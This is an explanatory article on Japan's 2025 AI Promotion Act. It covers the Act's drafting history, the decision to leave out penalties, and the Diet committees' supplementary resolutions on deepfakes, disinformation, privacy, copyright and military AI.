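# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act: the Diet debate over the "most AI-friendly country" goal and the protection of rights

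## What is the AI Promotion Act, and what did "most AI-friendly country" mean?

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, enacted it on 28 May 2025. The Act sets principles for national AI policy and creates a headquarters under the prime minister. Businesses that use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but face no penalty if they refuse. Ministers presented the law as a step towards making Japan the "most AI-friendly country". Opposition members pressed them on what such a country would do for people harmed by AI, though most of their parties voted for the bill.

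### The Diet and the bill's path

The Diet has two chambers, the House of Representatives (the lower house) and the House of Councillors (the upper house), and a bill normally must pass both. Most of the close questioning of the responsible minister happens in committee, where members vote before the full chamber does. The Cabinet Committee of each house handled this bill. A committee can adopt a supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*) with a bill, stating what the government should do when it applies the law. The resolution has political weight but no legal force.

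The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its coalition partner Komeito had lost their lower-house majority in October 2024, so the government needed votes from outside the coalition to pass the bill. The cabinet approved the bill and submitted it on 28 February 2025, according to the announcement of *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The lower house passed it on 24 April and the upper house on 28 May. Most provisions took effect on 4 June, the day of promulgation. The chapters on the national AI plan and the headquarters took effect on 1 September, within the three months that the Act allowed.

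The Act is a basic law, or "fundamental law" in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Such a law sets principles, plans and institutions and leaves detailed duties to other laws. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video therefore still has to rely on the Civil Code, the Penal Code or another existing statute.

### Where the slogan came from

The slogan predates the bill and began in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). On 11 April 2024 the party's AI project team published a white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), with the subtitle "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country". The team, chaired by the lawmaker Taira Masaaki, had started work in February 2023, according to a timeline in *生成AIの産業における可能性*, a set of slides by Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council. The white paper's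 strategy covered competitiveness, meaning wider use, research and infrastructure, as well as safety, which included governance, AI-generated disinformation and copyright, so the party used "AI-friendly" to mean protection as well as promotion.

On 4 February 2025 Taira, by then digital minister, addressed a joint meeting of the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), he said Japan would aim to be the world's most AI-friendly country by minimising risk and maximising benefit, and that this basic stance would not waver. He did not explain how to choose between these aims when they conflict.

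Taira was a leading advocate, but Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for science and technology policy, was in charge of the bill. Closing the same meeting, Kiuchi promised to aim for a bill in the current Diet session and said, in a slightly different phrase, that Japan would become the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. He repeated the phrase on 14 May, after the bill had passed the lower house, at a meeting of ministries that he chaired and Taira attended as adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第2回）議事要旨* (2025), he also told officials there that the lower-house debate had covered deepfake pornography, and asked them to keep applying existing laws and guidelines and monitoring developments.

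The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing. "AI-friendly" is vague enough to include the public's trust. "Easiest to develop and use" is about developers and users, and the person in the fake video may be neither. Kiuchi's version went into the Cabinet Office's official one-page summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, directly after a pledge to both promote innovation and respond to risk. In English, the government now uses the party's wording. The translation of the first AI Basic Plan, issued in January 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026), has "the most AI-friendly country in the world" as its basic concept. The July 2026 plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) keeps the phrase and puts "Trustworthy AI" at the core of the effort.

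### The change of course in 2024

In early 2024 a law with penalties looked quite likely. Sugiyama and Komiya, in *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, wrote for Reuters that the LDP team would draft penal rules for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That February four lawyers and a professor from the team's working group proposed a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). The government would designate developers whose models exceeded a certain scale or served certain purposes. These developers would have seven duties, adapted from the voluntary commitments American companies had made in 2023. The duties included adversarial safety testing for high-risk uses, security for unreleased model weights and publication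 of a model's abilities and limits. Developers would report regularly on their compliance, and officials could demand further reports and inspect premises after a breach or an incident. The proposal included fines and criminal penalties to enforce these rules but left the amounts open.

The drafters justified the Act largely by the government's need for information. They imagined that a frontier model from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework Japan launched in 2023, could spread through Japan while the government knew nothing about its training data or security. They also imagined an accident involving an American model. The developer would respond first to the authorities in Europe and the United States, which had legal powers over it, and Japan would receive less information and receive it later than they did.

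The government's AI Strategy Team was more tentative in May 2024. Its paper for the Cabinet Office, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), suggested examining whether Japan needed legislation to supplement its voluntary guidelines for developers of high-impact, high-risk models. If so, the law could set the basic duties and a specialist body could work out the details with industry. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, by Habuka Hiroki, later described both the February draft and the May paper as recommending new regulation for large models. That description fits the February draft better, because the May paper left open whether a law was needed.

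The tone had already shifted by August, when the study group first met. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio told that meeting that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business and able to adapt as the technology changed (Japan Up Close, 2024). The group's interim report, the Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), finalized on 4 February 2025, dropped the idea of special duties for the largest models. Its members wanted the government to use existing laws first and to regulate only where it could not expect businesses to act on their own. They doubted that model size was a good trigger for regulation, since capable models no longer had to be large. They also tabulated fourteen kinds of AI risk against the laws that already applied, from defamation and fraud law for deepfakes to product liability for a malfunctioning car. The only risk with no law listed was the loss of control over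 an artificial general intelligence. Much of the Diet debate was about the gap between having a relevant law and having an adequate one.

The study group wanted legislation to establish a central body with a national strategy and a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information and cooperation. The bill followed that outline closely.

To explain the retreat from the tougher proposal, Habuka points to the mood abroad, including President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's AI order and European worries about overregulation, and to the LDP's loss of its majority, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass. The repeal itself probably explains little, because it came on 20 January 2025, after the study group had published its draft on 26 December, and officials told the February meeting that the later revisions did not alter the substance. Trump's election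 in November and the LDP's lost majority fit the dates better. The retreat was also not simply the result of new people replacing old ones, since three of the five drafters of the tougher proposal, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai Naoto, attended the February meeting as members, and the minutes record no objection from anyone to the lighter report.

### What the public told the government

The government took comments on the draft report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

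The individuals mostly wanted more protection. According to the officials' summary, they thought existing laws and guidelines were not enough and Japan needed rules with penalties. Many asked for compulsory disclosure of training data, and for watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes. Some objected that the study group had not heard from the people whose work is used to train the models (its hearings had included Google, Microsoft and Meta). One commenter criticised the slogan, arguing that if the public was so uneasy, Japan should aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI. The organisations worried more that investigations and certification schemes might burden companies or expose their secrets, and they asked for clear definitions and rules compatible with those abroad.

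The 4,217 comments came from 1,868 people who chose to write in, so they don't reliably show how common these views were in Japan. But the government had received the demand for penalties before the bill reached the Diet. Officials responded by adding to the text, for example on guidelines for reducing inappropriate outputs, but did not change the overall approach.

### The government's figures

The government's one-page summary of the bill had better evidence on public opinion. It gave two reasons for legislating, with figures for each: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about it.

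The summary cites two reports to show Japan's lag in AI. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024 ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, with about $0.7 billion. The United States had $67.2 billion and Britain, in third place, had $3.8 billion. The communications ministry's 2024 white paper put the share of individuals using generative AI at 9% in Japan, compared with 56% in China, 46% in the United States and 35% in Germany. The gap was proportionally narrower among companies, at 47% in Japan and 85% in the United States.

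The figures on anxiety came from a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, while 77% thought that AI needed regulation. The summary compares Japan with three other countries, and Japan has the highest demand for regulation of the four. The interim report covers all 17 countries in the survey, with about 1,000 respondents in each. Japan's 77% was in the middle of that range, but its 13% was the lowest. Japan stood out for its low confidence in existing rules, which is awkward for a policy of relying on existing law.

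In the later debate, supporters of promotion could cite the 9% and the $0.7 billion, and critics could cite the 13% and the 77%. The government argued that the two problems were connected, because people who do not trust a technology will not use it. The interim report provides some support for this from a separate Japanese survey of people who were undecided about generative AI or did not want to use it. Asked what would make them want to use it, 22% chose a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use, and similar shares chose a way to tell fact from falsehood and rules on privacy. The link is real but modest, since only a minority chose each safeguard. If lack of trust is what holds back use, the figures support stronger protection at least as well as they support a light law.

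### What the Act contains

The Act has 28 articles in four chapters, plus supplementary provisions. Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation database, publishes the bilingual text as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025).

Article 3 sets out the Act's principles, starting with promotion. Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive, partly for national security. The fourth paragraph, on protection, requires the state to take measures such as securing transparency in how organisations develop and use AI, on the grounds that improper purposes or methods could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's rights and interests. The paragraph creates no right that an individual could enforce in court.

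Articles 4 to 8 assign responsibilities. Research institutions and citizens are to "endeavor" to cooperate with government measures, while businesses "must" cooperate under Article 7. That article covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services or who intends to use AI in business, with no exception for foreign companies, which supply much of the generative AI that Japanese people use. This duty to cooperate carries no penalty, and what it requires depends on the measures the government adopts.

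Two of those measures, Articles 13 and 16, bear most directly on rights. Article 13 has the state draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms, in practice mainly the Hiroshima AI Process. Article 16 has the state gather information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, the state gives guidance, advice and information to developers, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". If an image generator produced sexual pictures of real people, for example, officials could study the case, advise the company and, under Article 7, expect it to cooperate. They would need a power under another statute to issue an order or a fine.

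Article 18 requires the government to have a national AI Basic Plan. The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes it. Articles 19 to 28 establish the headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other cabinet minister is a member. Under Article 25, the headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies. It can also ask anyone else, including private companies, for cooperation when it finds a particular need.

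The last operative provision is the review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions. The government is to examine how the Act is operating in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds that necessary. The clause sets no deadline and does not commit the government to any particular change.

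## Why did the law contain no penalties, and how was that challenged?

The government decided against penalties in January 2025, a month before the bill reached the Diet. On 20 January, *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported, citing officials, that the bill would contain neither penalties nor improvement orders. Instead, the government would investigate serious misuse, such as AI that assisted cyberattacks or fraud or encouraged discrimination. It would advise the company involved and could then publish its name.

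### The government's reasons

The government first pointed to Japan's existing laws. Its one-page summary presented the bill as an addition to the Penal Code and sector laws, and the interim report had matched nearly every risk it listed to an existing statute. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office also wrote a long explanation of the draft for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before the cabinet approves them. The explanation gave examples of misuse: a swindler who clones someone's voice, a developer who trains a model to produce malware or knowingly leaves a pirate site in its training data, and an employee who types customers' details into a chatbot without knowing who will receive them.

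The argument that existing laws are enough holds for a swindler who uses an AI-generated voice, because fraud is a crime whatever tool he uses. It is weaker for the company that supplied the voice generator, which may have broken no law. Outsiders cannot judge whether that company took sensible precautions unless it answers questions.

Fukuoka Shinnosuke, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, defended the lack of penalties while the bill was before the Diet. In *AI新法を読み解く*, Fukuoka (2025) argued that AI has too many uses for penalties to fit well in one general law, and that legislators can weigh the interests more finely in sector laws, such as those on medicines and medical devices or road vehicles. He therefore thought it wrong to call the bill ineffective for having no penalties, but he conceded that some sector laws had not caught up with AI. This is a large concession, because leaving penalties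 to sector laws only works if ministries amend the outdated ones. Article 10 requires the state to take the necessary legislative measures, but it sets no deadline, and the drafters told the bureau that many other laws have a similar clause.

The government also worried about deterring investment, which had at first made it wary of any AI statute. Fukuoka mentioned the chilling effect of penalties too. The speed of AI development added to the worry. According to the drafting paper, AI research, development and deployment happen almost at once, so products reach the public before anyone fully understands their risks and before international standards exist. Detailed duties written in 2025 might soon have been out of date, as the study group thought model size already was.

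That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a much weaker one against a power to demand information, which does not depend on how a model is built. If products reach the public before their risks are understood, officials have more need to question their developers.

Lighter regulation may not be better for investment. In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), Nakayama Keita of Waseda University accepted that leaving out penalties could protect Japanese research and competitiveness. But companies need to know what is legal and what precautions they should take, and he found the Act unclear on both. It also has no general rule on who is liable when an AI product injures someone. He thought this uncertainty could hold back innovation.

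Nakayama's underlying objection is to vagueness, and a fine for breaching Article 7's open-ended duty would have made that problem worse. Fukuoka noted that the Act's very broad definition of AI hardly mattered, because no penalty depended on it. The government could not have just added a penalty clause to this bill, because a law with penalties would have needed specific duties for a defined group of companies, as the tougher proposal of February 2024 had.

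### Why officials expected companies to cooperate

The drafters modelled much of the bill on a 2014 law promoting health and medical research, which requires businesses only to "endeavor" to cooperate with the state. They made the duty firmer for AI businesses by dropping "endeavor", because businesses connect research with the rest of society. Their explanation of the article gives no consequence for refusing to cooperate.

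They told the bureau that existing international norms, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, did not necessarily require countries to make compliance mandatory, so non-binding guidelines would be enough.

The drafting paper also cited a poll from March and April 2024 to support the government's argument that anxiety holds back use. About 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The poll can't show whether anxiety kept people from using AI, since using it may itself make people more hopeful. If anxiety does hold back use, the AI industry benefits from dealing with harmful cases openly. But a company that explains its own failure faces embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while its competitors gain most of the resulting public trust.

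Rules without penalties can still change what companies do. One Asia Lawyers Group, which advises businesses on compliance, counted only Article 7 as addressed to companies in substance. But in *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026) it warned companies against concluding that they need not act, because the government's guidelines shape working practice. That is plausible for a company with a compliance department and customers in Japan, but it may not apply to one that has decided not to respond to the government.

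### The challenge to voluntary cooperation

Some people in the governing LDP wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, according to The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), an English version of an editorial in the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers. The government decided against penalties. The editorial, published in English on 11 March, called the planned regulation insufficient and asked, "Without any enforceable measures, will development companies follow the government's guidance?" It urged the government and the parties to consider revising the bill.

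The newspaper's examples support this unevenly. It described videos in which AI-generated celebrities promoted fraudulent investments, and a public consultation on energy policy that drew a record 40,000 submissions. Opponents of nuclear power were believed to have produced about 4,000 of those with AI. The investment videos were already fraud, and the main difficulty for police is probably finding the people behind them. The mass comments may not have been illegal, and the maker of an ordinary chatbot could hardly have prevented them. Penalties for uncooperative developers would have done little in either case, though the question about guidance doesn't depend on these examples.

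The government defended the lack of penalties by saying that companies would have a legal duty to cooperate, that officials could publish the names of companies that behaved badly, and that other laws would punish actual crimes. But in the plan that Jiji Press described, the investigations were for serious cases that the Penal Code and other existing laws could not deal with. By the government's own description, then, no other law would cover those cases if a company ignored the advice.

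The study group's principle was to regulate only where businesses would not act on their own. Kiuchi told the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025 that the government had drawn on the interim report for the bill, according to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The principle justifies starting with voluntary cooperation. But a company that has refused a reasonable request surely will not act on its own, so the principle also seems to justify measures for when cooperation fails, and the bill had very few of these.

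### A foreign provider that refuses to explain

Suppose a foreign company's chatbot falsely tells Japanese users that a named doctor lost her licence for abusing patients. The company ignores her complaints, and officials want to know why the chatbot made the claim and whether it is making similar false claims about other people.

Article 16 of the 2025 Act lets officials study the case, gather evidence from the doctor and from users, and work out countermeasures. They can ask the company what data it used, how it filters statements about real people and how many similar complaints it has received. The AI Strategic Headquarters can also request the company's help under Article 25, although the drafters expected to use that part of the article for interviews with outside experts. Officials can then advise the company to block the false claim, check for others and open a complaints channel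 in Japanese.

Article 7 requires the company to cooperate, wherever it is based. If it refuses, officials can tell it that it is failing in its duty, but they can't use the Act to compel an answer, inspect its offices, order it to correct the chatbot, suspend the service or impose a fine.

Other laws may help the doctor. She can sue for defamation, and the privacy regulator can act if the company has mishandled her personal data. But both depend on showing what happened and who was responsible. The company holds much of that evidence, and the Act gives her no right to an explanation.

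A penalty would probably have made a large provider with a Japanese subsidiary and many Japanese customers more likely to respond to a request, which was the February 2024 drafters' argument for binding duties. A small provider with no office or assets in Japan might ignore a fine almost as easily as a letter. To enforce the fine, officials would need help from a foreign regulator, or from the app stores and payment companies that the provider depends on. The objection that a foreign company can ignore a request without legal consequences is therefore correct, but penalties would solve only part of the problem.

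### Could the government publish the company's name?

Publicity was the closest thing to a sanction in the January plan. Jiji Press reported that the bill would allow the government to publicly name a company after giving it guidance, but no article of the Act expressly allows this.

The closest the Act comes to a penalty is the list of measures in Article 16, which was already in the January draft. The drafters told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that they had in mind warning the public about cases that might infringe people's rights, working on new policies and changing existing systems. Their explanation does not mention naming companies, and the government's one-page summary lists only guidance, advice and information.

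The case for such a power therefore depends on how the law is interpreted. Fukuoka thought Article 16 allowed the state to name malicious businesses to prevent harm to the public. This is a sensible reading, since a warning about a dangerous chatbot is of little use unless it identifies the chatbot. Naming a company to punish it for not responding is different, because Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat someone unfavourably for not following administrative guidance, which is voluntary. In the doctor's case, officials would have a fairly strong legal basis for announcing that the chatbot was producing false accusations about real people, but a weaker one for publishing the company's name only because it had not replied.

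The effect of an official warning would also depend on who received it. A well-known company selling to Japanese banks or schools has a lot to lose, but an anonymous operator of a voice-cloning tool for fraud has very little to lose and might even gain customers from the attention.

### What the two committees asked for

The Diet did not add penalties to the bill, but both Cabinet Committees addressed uncooperative companies in their supplementary resolutions. The lower house committee adopted its 15-item resolution on 24 April 2025. In item 9, it asked the government to respect trade secrets and intellectual property when investigating or advising companies, and to avoid demanding too much work or disclosure from them. In the same item, it asked the government to study effective measures against companies that do not respond to guidance or advice on matters that could create serious risks,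 and to take any measures the study showed to be necessary.

The two requests are compatible, because officials can ask for little in ordinary cases and still have stronger tools for a dangerous one. They are harder to reconcile when both apply to the same case. The foreign provider in our example could reply that its filters are a trade secret and that the questions are too burdensome, and it might be right. The Act has no procedure for deciding whether a refusal is justified, which a formal power to demand information would normally need. Any study under item 9 would have to address this as well as the size of a fine.

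Item 9 also leaves the choice of measure open. The committee's phrase "effective measures" could cover penalties, binding orders, a clear power to publish names or something else. The government could carry out the study, conclude that it needed nothing new and still have done what the committee asked. But the committee would probably not have asked for the study if it had thought guidance and advice were enough.

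Item 14 addresses gaps in the law, whether or not companies cooperate. The committee asked the government to keep up with the latest knowledge on AI risks. If a new risk emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle, the committee wanted the government to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, and to act on its findings. Under this "risk-based approach", an AI system that makes medical decisions could face firm duties, while one that sorts holiday photographs could face none.

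The condition in item 14 is rather narrow, because the committee wrote of risks that have already emerged. The drafters had described the Act's review clause more broadly to the bureau, saying the government would consider changes, including legislation, when a new risk had emerged or when it expected one to emerge. Item 14 does not prevent the government from acting early, since the committee also asked for continual study of risks. But the drafters' version is better, because waiting until the harm is visible could be a serious mistake with the most severe risks.

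The upper house committee went further than the lower house on companies that do not respond to guidance. Its 20-item resolution of 27 May split the lower house's item 9 in two. Item 13 kept the request to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens, while item 14 covered cases where AI had infringed people's rights. In those cases, the committee wanted officials to collect information quickly from companies and users, share it routinely and detect accidents early. It also asked the government to strengthen international cooperation and study effective measures for dealing with foreign businesses and with companies that do not respond to guidance.

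The upper house text drops the lower house's condition about serious risks, so a false accusation against one doctor would more clearly qualify. It also names foreign businesses as a separate problem, which the lower house's item 9 did not. The upper house committee repeated the request about risk-based regulation unchanged as item 19. Its resolution opens more firmly, saying that the government "should take appropriate measures" on the points listed, whereas the lower house had asked the government to bear them in mind. Neither committee set a deadline for the government to finish its studies or report back.

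## What did members ask for on deepfakes, disinformation and privacy, and how did their parties vote?

Both houses passed the bill without changing its text, so whatever critics gained on particular harms is in the two supplementary resolutions. The Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan (CDP), the largest opposition party, set out its two main complaints in *国会レポート2025* (2025), an account of its year in the Diet. It said the bill lacked a principle that people should be at the centre of AI development and use, and had no explicit measures against deepfake pornography, including pornography of children.

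### Sexual deepfakes

Suppose a man copies a 30-year-old colleague's photograph from their company's website and uses an app to turn it into a realistic nude picture of her. If he posts the picture under her name, he may be guilty of defamation under the Penal Code, though prosecutors can charge him only if she files a complaint. If the picture is explicit enough, he may also break the ban on distributing obscene material. She can sue him for damages. Since April 2025, the Information Distribution Platform Act has also required the largest platforms to respond to removal requests from people whose rights a post infringes.

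These laws mostly deal with distribution. If the man keeps the picture on his phone, he has probably committed no crime. The 2014 law against revenge pornography does not apply, because it covers recordings of a person's real body and the body in this picture is invented. The defamation charge depends on his alleging something about her, so if he labels the picture as AI-made, he can argue that he alleged nothing. The app's developer has usually broken no law.

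If the person in the photograph is 15, Japan's child pornography law could in principle apply even to a man who shows the picture to nobody, because it protects everyone under 18 and punishes possession for sexual purposes as well as distribution. The law protects only real children, so it would not apply if the app had invented the whole child. A computer-made picture of a real child can qualify, and in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of real girls. In our example only the girl's face is real, and in 2025 it was unclear whether that was enough.

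Whether the toughest existing law applied therefore depended on whose body the picture showed, though that hardly changes the harm to the girl, whose classmates recognise her face.

Kiuchi's response in May was to keep applying existing laws and guidelines and watch developments. That is a reasonable way to deal with people who post deepfake pictures, but a poor way to deal with people who only keep them, or with a developer who sells the app to thousands of users.

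The lower house committee went somewhat further in item 4 of its resolution. According to the Cabinet Office copy, it wanted strict enforcement of existing laws against deepfake pornography, especially where it used images of children, as well as protection for victims and stronger requests to website operators to remove illegal material. It also asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results. The removal request has the same weakness as the existing laws, because it covers only illegal material and the legal status of some of these pictures was the problem. The study was more valuable because it could have led to a new offence.

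The upper house committee repeated all this in item 5 of its own resolution and added two requests, according to the Cabinet Office text. It asked the government to make filing criminal complaints less of a burden for victims and to use education to prevent such cases. Making complaints easier would help the woman in the first example, who has to take the picture to the police herself before anyone can prosecute.

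The Act's own contribution was Article 16, which provides for studying cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Without waiting for the AI Strategic Headquarters to be set up, officials used it to survey the apps that can produce sexual deepfakes, the harm to victims and how the pictures spread. The Cabinet Office summary of the results found that advances in AI had made such pictures easy to produce. A nonprofit group working on the problem was learning of more victims, and officials feared the number would keep growing. They promised to keep studying the problem with other ministries and to consider necessary countermeasures.

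This work is useful because the government needs to identify these apps before it can regulate them or ask app stores to drop them. But the work gave neither the woman nor the girl a new remedy, and it mostly confirmed what members had worried about in the spring.

### False information in elections and disasters

Some false content was already criminal too. The Public Offices Election Act punishes false statements meant to stop a candidate from winning, such as an AI-generated video of the candidate confessing to bribery. If someone posts a fake picture of a collapsed bridge after an earthquake and rescuers go to the wrong place, the police may treat it as obstruction of business. But these laws work only afterwards, when people have already voted or rescuers have lost time, and only if the police can identify the person responsible.

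For a faster response, the government relied on platforms and the public's judgment. The platform law suits the election video better than the picture of the bridge, because the candidate can ask for the video's removal on the grounds that it damages her reputation. The picture damages nobody's reputation, so there may be no one with a right to complain, and the platform applies its own rules.

Yakura Katsuo of Komeito, a party in the governing coalition, also worried about speed. On 22 May 2025, six days before the AI bill passed, he prepared a question for the justice minister about a separate bill to create a database of civil court judgments. He feared that AI systems trained on the judgments would misread them, that the errors would spread on social media, and that the government had no quick way to respond. In their draft reply, officials at the Ministry of Justice (2025) described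 false output as a general risk of using AI and false information on social media as a serious problem with or without AI. They expected prevention to follow the government's overall policy on AI, while the ministry would monitor how people used the judgments and take steps such as educating users. In a note to the draft, the officials admitted that cancelling an abusive user's contract with the database was hardly a quick remedy.

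This reply is hard to reconcile with the government's reliance on existing laws, because one of the ministries that run those laws was leaving the harm to AI policy. It was only one draft answer on a narrow subject, but it shows how a problem can be left unaddressed by both existing laws and AI policy.

The lower house resolution has no item specifically on false information. The closest is item 3, a request that the government explain AI's risks to businesses and the public and teach AI literacy in schools and adult education. The upper house committee kept that request and added item 12, in which it asked for more research into technology that reduces the spread of false information and the encouragement of discrimination, and for wider use of that technology. The committee also asked the government to encourage AI businesses to be transparent and to prevent inappropriate outputs.

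AI literacy classes are a weak defence against a good fake. They can teach people to distrust a sensational video and look for a second source, but they can't help people spot a fake that has no noticeable flaws, and few people check anything during an earthquake. Technical measures are more promising for the big commercial services, but they do little about someone who runs a freely available model on his own computer and removes the safeguards.

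According to the CDP's account, the lower house's Commission on the Constitution also discussed fake news, in connection with rules for referendums. The AI bill had no rules on elections. A later amendment requires labels on realistic AI-made images in online election material, but it does not take effect until March 2027.

### Privacy

The Act's principles mention leaks of personal information, but the Act gives people no right to see, correct or object to what an AI system does with their data.

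The day after the bill was submitted, Takagi (2025), a Japanese critic of the government's data policy, published *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる*. He had given the bill to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked it to attack the text from the standpoint of data protection. Claude wrote most of the post, including a long and rather overheated essay, so little of it is expert opinion. In his own brief remarks, Takagi said that the bill dealt only with leaks and contained no trace of fairness, and he complained that people thought Japan's privacy law was only a ban on leaks.

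A woman could be rejected for a job because an AI system scoring her video interview marked her down for her accent, even if none of her data leaked. Under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general privacy law, she can ask what data the company holds about her and have factual errors corrected. But she has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. European law gives that right in many such cases, but the AI Promotion Act did not add it in Japan.

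The Article 16 survey that covered sexual deepfakes also covered AI in hiring and personnel management. It found that vendors in Japan were already selling systems to support interviews, pay assessments and staff placement. Only some companies used them, but officials expected that more would. Officials promised to consider countermeasures only "if necessary", a weaker commitment than they made on deepfakes.

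The APPI, where the government could say such rights belonged, was itself under review, and part of the plan was to loosen it. On 5 February 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, proposed exceptions to the rule that organisations need a person's consent to collect sensitive data or share personal data with others. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, the exceptions would let a developer collect sensitive information that was already public, such as someone's medical history, without consent if it used the information only to develop AI models. They would also let other organisations share personal data for that purpose without consent.

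The commission argued that the risk to individuals is low if nobody can trace the results back to them. That is convincing for ordinary statistics, such as an average recovery time calculated from 10,000 patients' records, which reveals nothing about any one patient. It is less convincing for a language model, which can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. A patient who once described her illness on a public forum would be relying on the developer to prevent this, and she might never learn that the developer had used her post.

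The commission had also been considering administrative fines for serious violations, which business groups opposed. Fines would have been a real change. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that administrative penalties are often a last resort in Japan, and gave the enforcement of the APPI as an example. The government did not submit a revision in that session; none of the 59 government bills on the CDP's list amends the APPI. The postponement delayed both the fines and the looser consent rules, so its effect on privacy was mixed. But it meant that members voted on an AI law that relied on the privacy law without knowing what the privacy law would soon require, which they learned only in 2026.

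The lower house committee's one request on personal information, item 8, is mainly about promoting AI use. The committee asked the government to help ministries, local governments and local businesses make active use of AI, and to protect personal information and other rights while doing so. The upper house committee used slightly firmer wording in item 11, asking the government to "ensure" that this use is proper, where the lower house committee had asked it to pay attention to this. The upper house committee also warned against using efficiency as an easy reason to cut staff. Neither committee asked for a right to object to automated decisions or mentioned the APPI revision.

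### Copyright, alignment and weapons

Since 2019, Japan has had an unusually generous copyright exception for training AI on protected works. According to the IAPP, regulators encouraged creators and technology companies to settle their disputes through measures such as licensing. In item 15, the lower house committee asked the government to study AI-related infringements of intellectual property and publicity rights, with new legislation as an option. Publicity rights protect the commercial value of a well-known person's name or likeness. They come from court decisions rather than a statute, so a voice actor whose cloned voice appears in an advertisement might have a claim but could not be sure of its limits.

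The upper house committee added, in item 20, that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders properly, which makes its request slightly more favourable to creators. But both versions are about infringement, and the copyright exception makes much training lawful. An illustrator who objects to the training itself would need the Diet to narrow the exception, which neither committee requested.

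In item 1 of both resolutions, the committees responded to the CDP's complaint about a human-centred principle by making respect for human dignity the basic condition for developing and using AI, citing principles the government had already adopted. They also asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human ethics, values and aims. This request was notable for a law mainly about competitiveness, but the committees attached no budget or programme to it.

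The sharpest recorded exchange was over military use. Before the lower house committee voted, Shiokawa Tetsuya of the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) called for a ban on military use of AI, according to *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, an English-language source close to his party. He began with the bill's principles, which describe AI as important for security. Japan and the United States had agreed in December 2023 to research AI jointly for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since shown a concept for unmanned aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa thought this was incompatible with Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war.

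Kegoya Masanori, a defence ministry official, replied that the aircraft's capabilities were still undecided. Kiuchi said the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Shiokawa had asked a broader question. He had described an American AI-piloted aircraft said to select targets under rough human instructions, and a government could build something similar without calling it fully autonomous. Shiokawa told Kiuchi that the distinction between full and partial autonomy was beside the point. Neither resolution mentions weapons.

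### The votes

The lower house committee approved the bill on 18 April 2025. According to Japan Press Weekly, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Komeito, the CDP and Nippon Ishin no Kai voted in favour, and the JCP and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against. The committee probably adopted its supplementary resolution the same day, since committees normally do so straight after voting on a bill. The Cabinet Office's copy of the resolution is dated 24 April, but this seems to be the date of the plenary vote. The CDP's table of bills lists 24 April as the day the full lower house passed the bill, and Japan Press Weekly had already covered the committee vote in a report dated 20 April.

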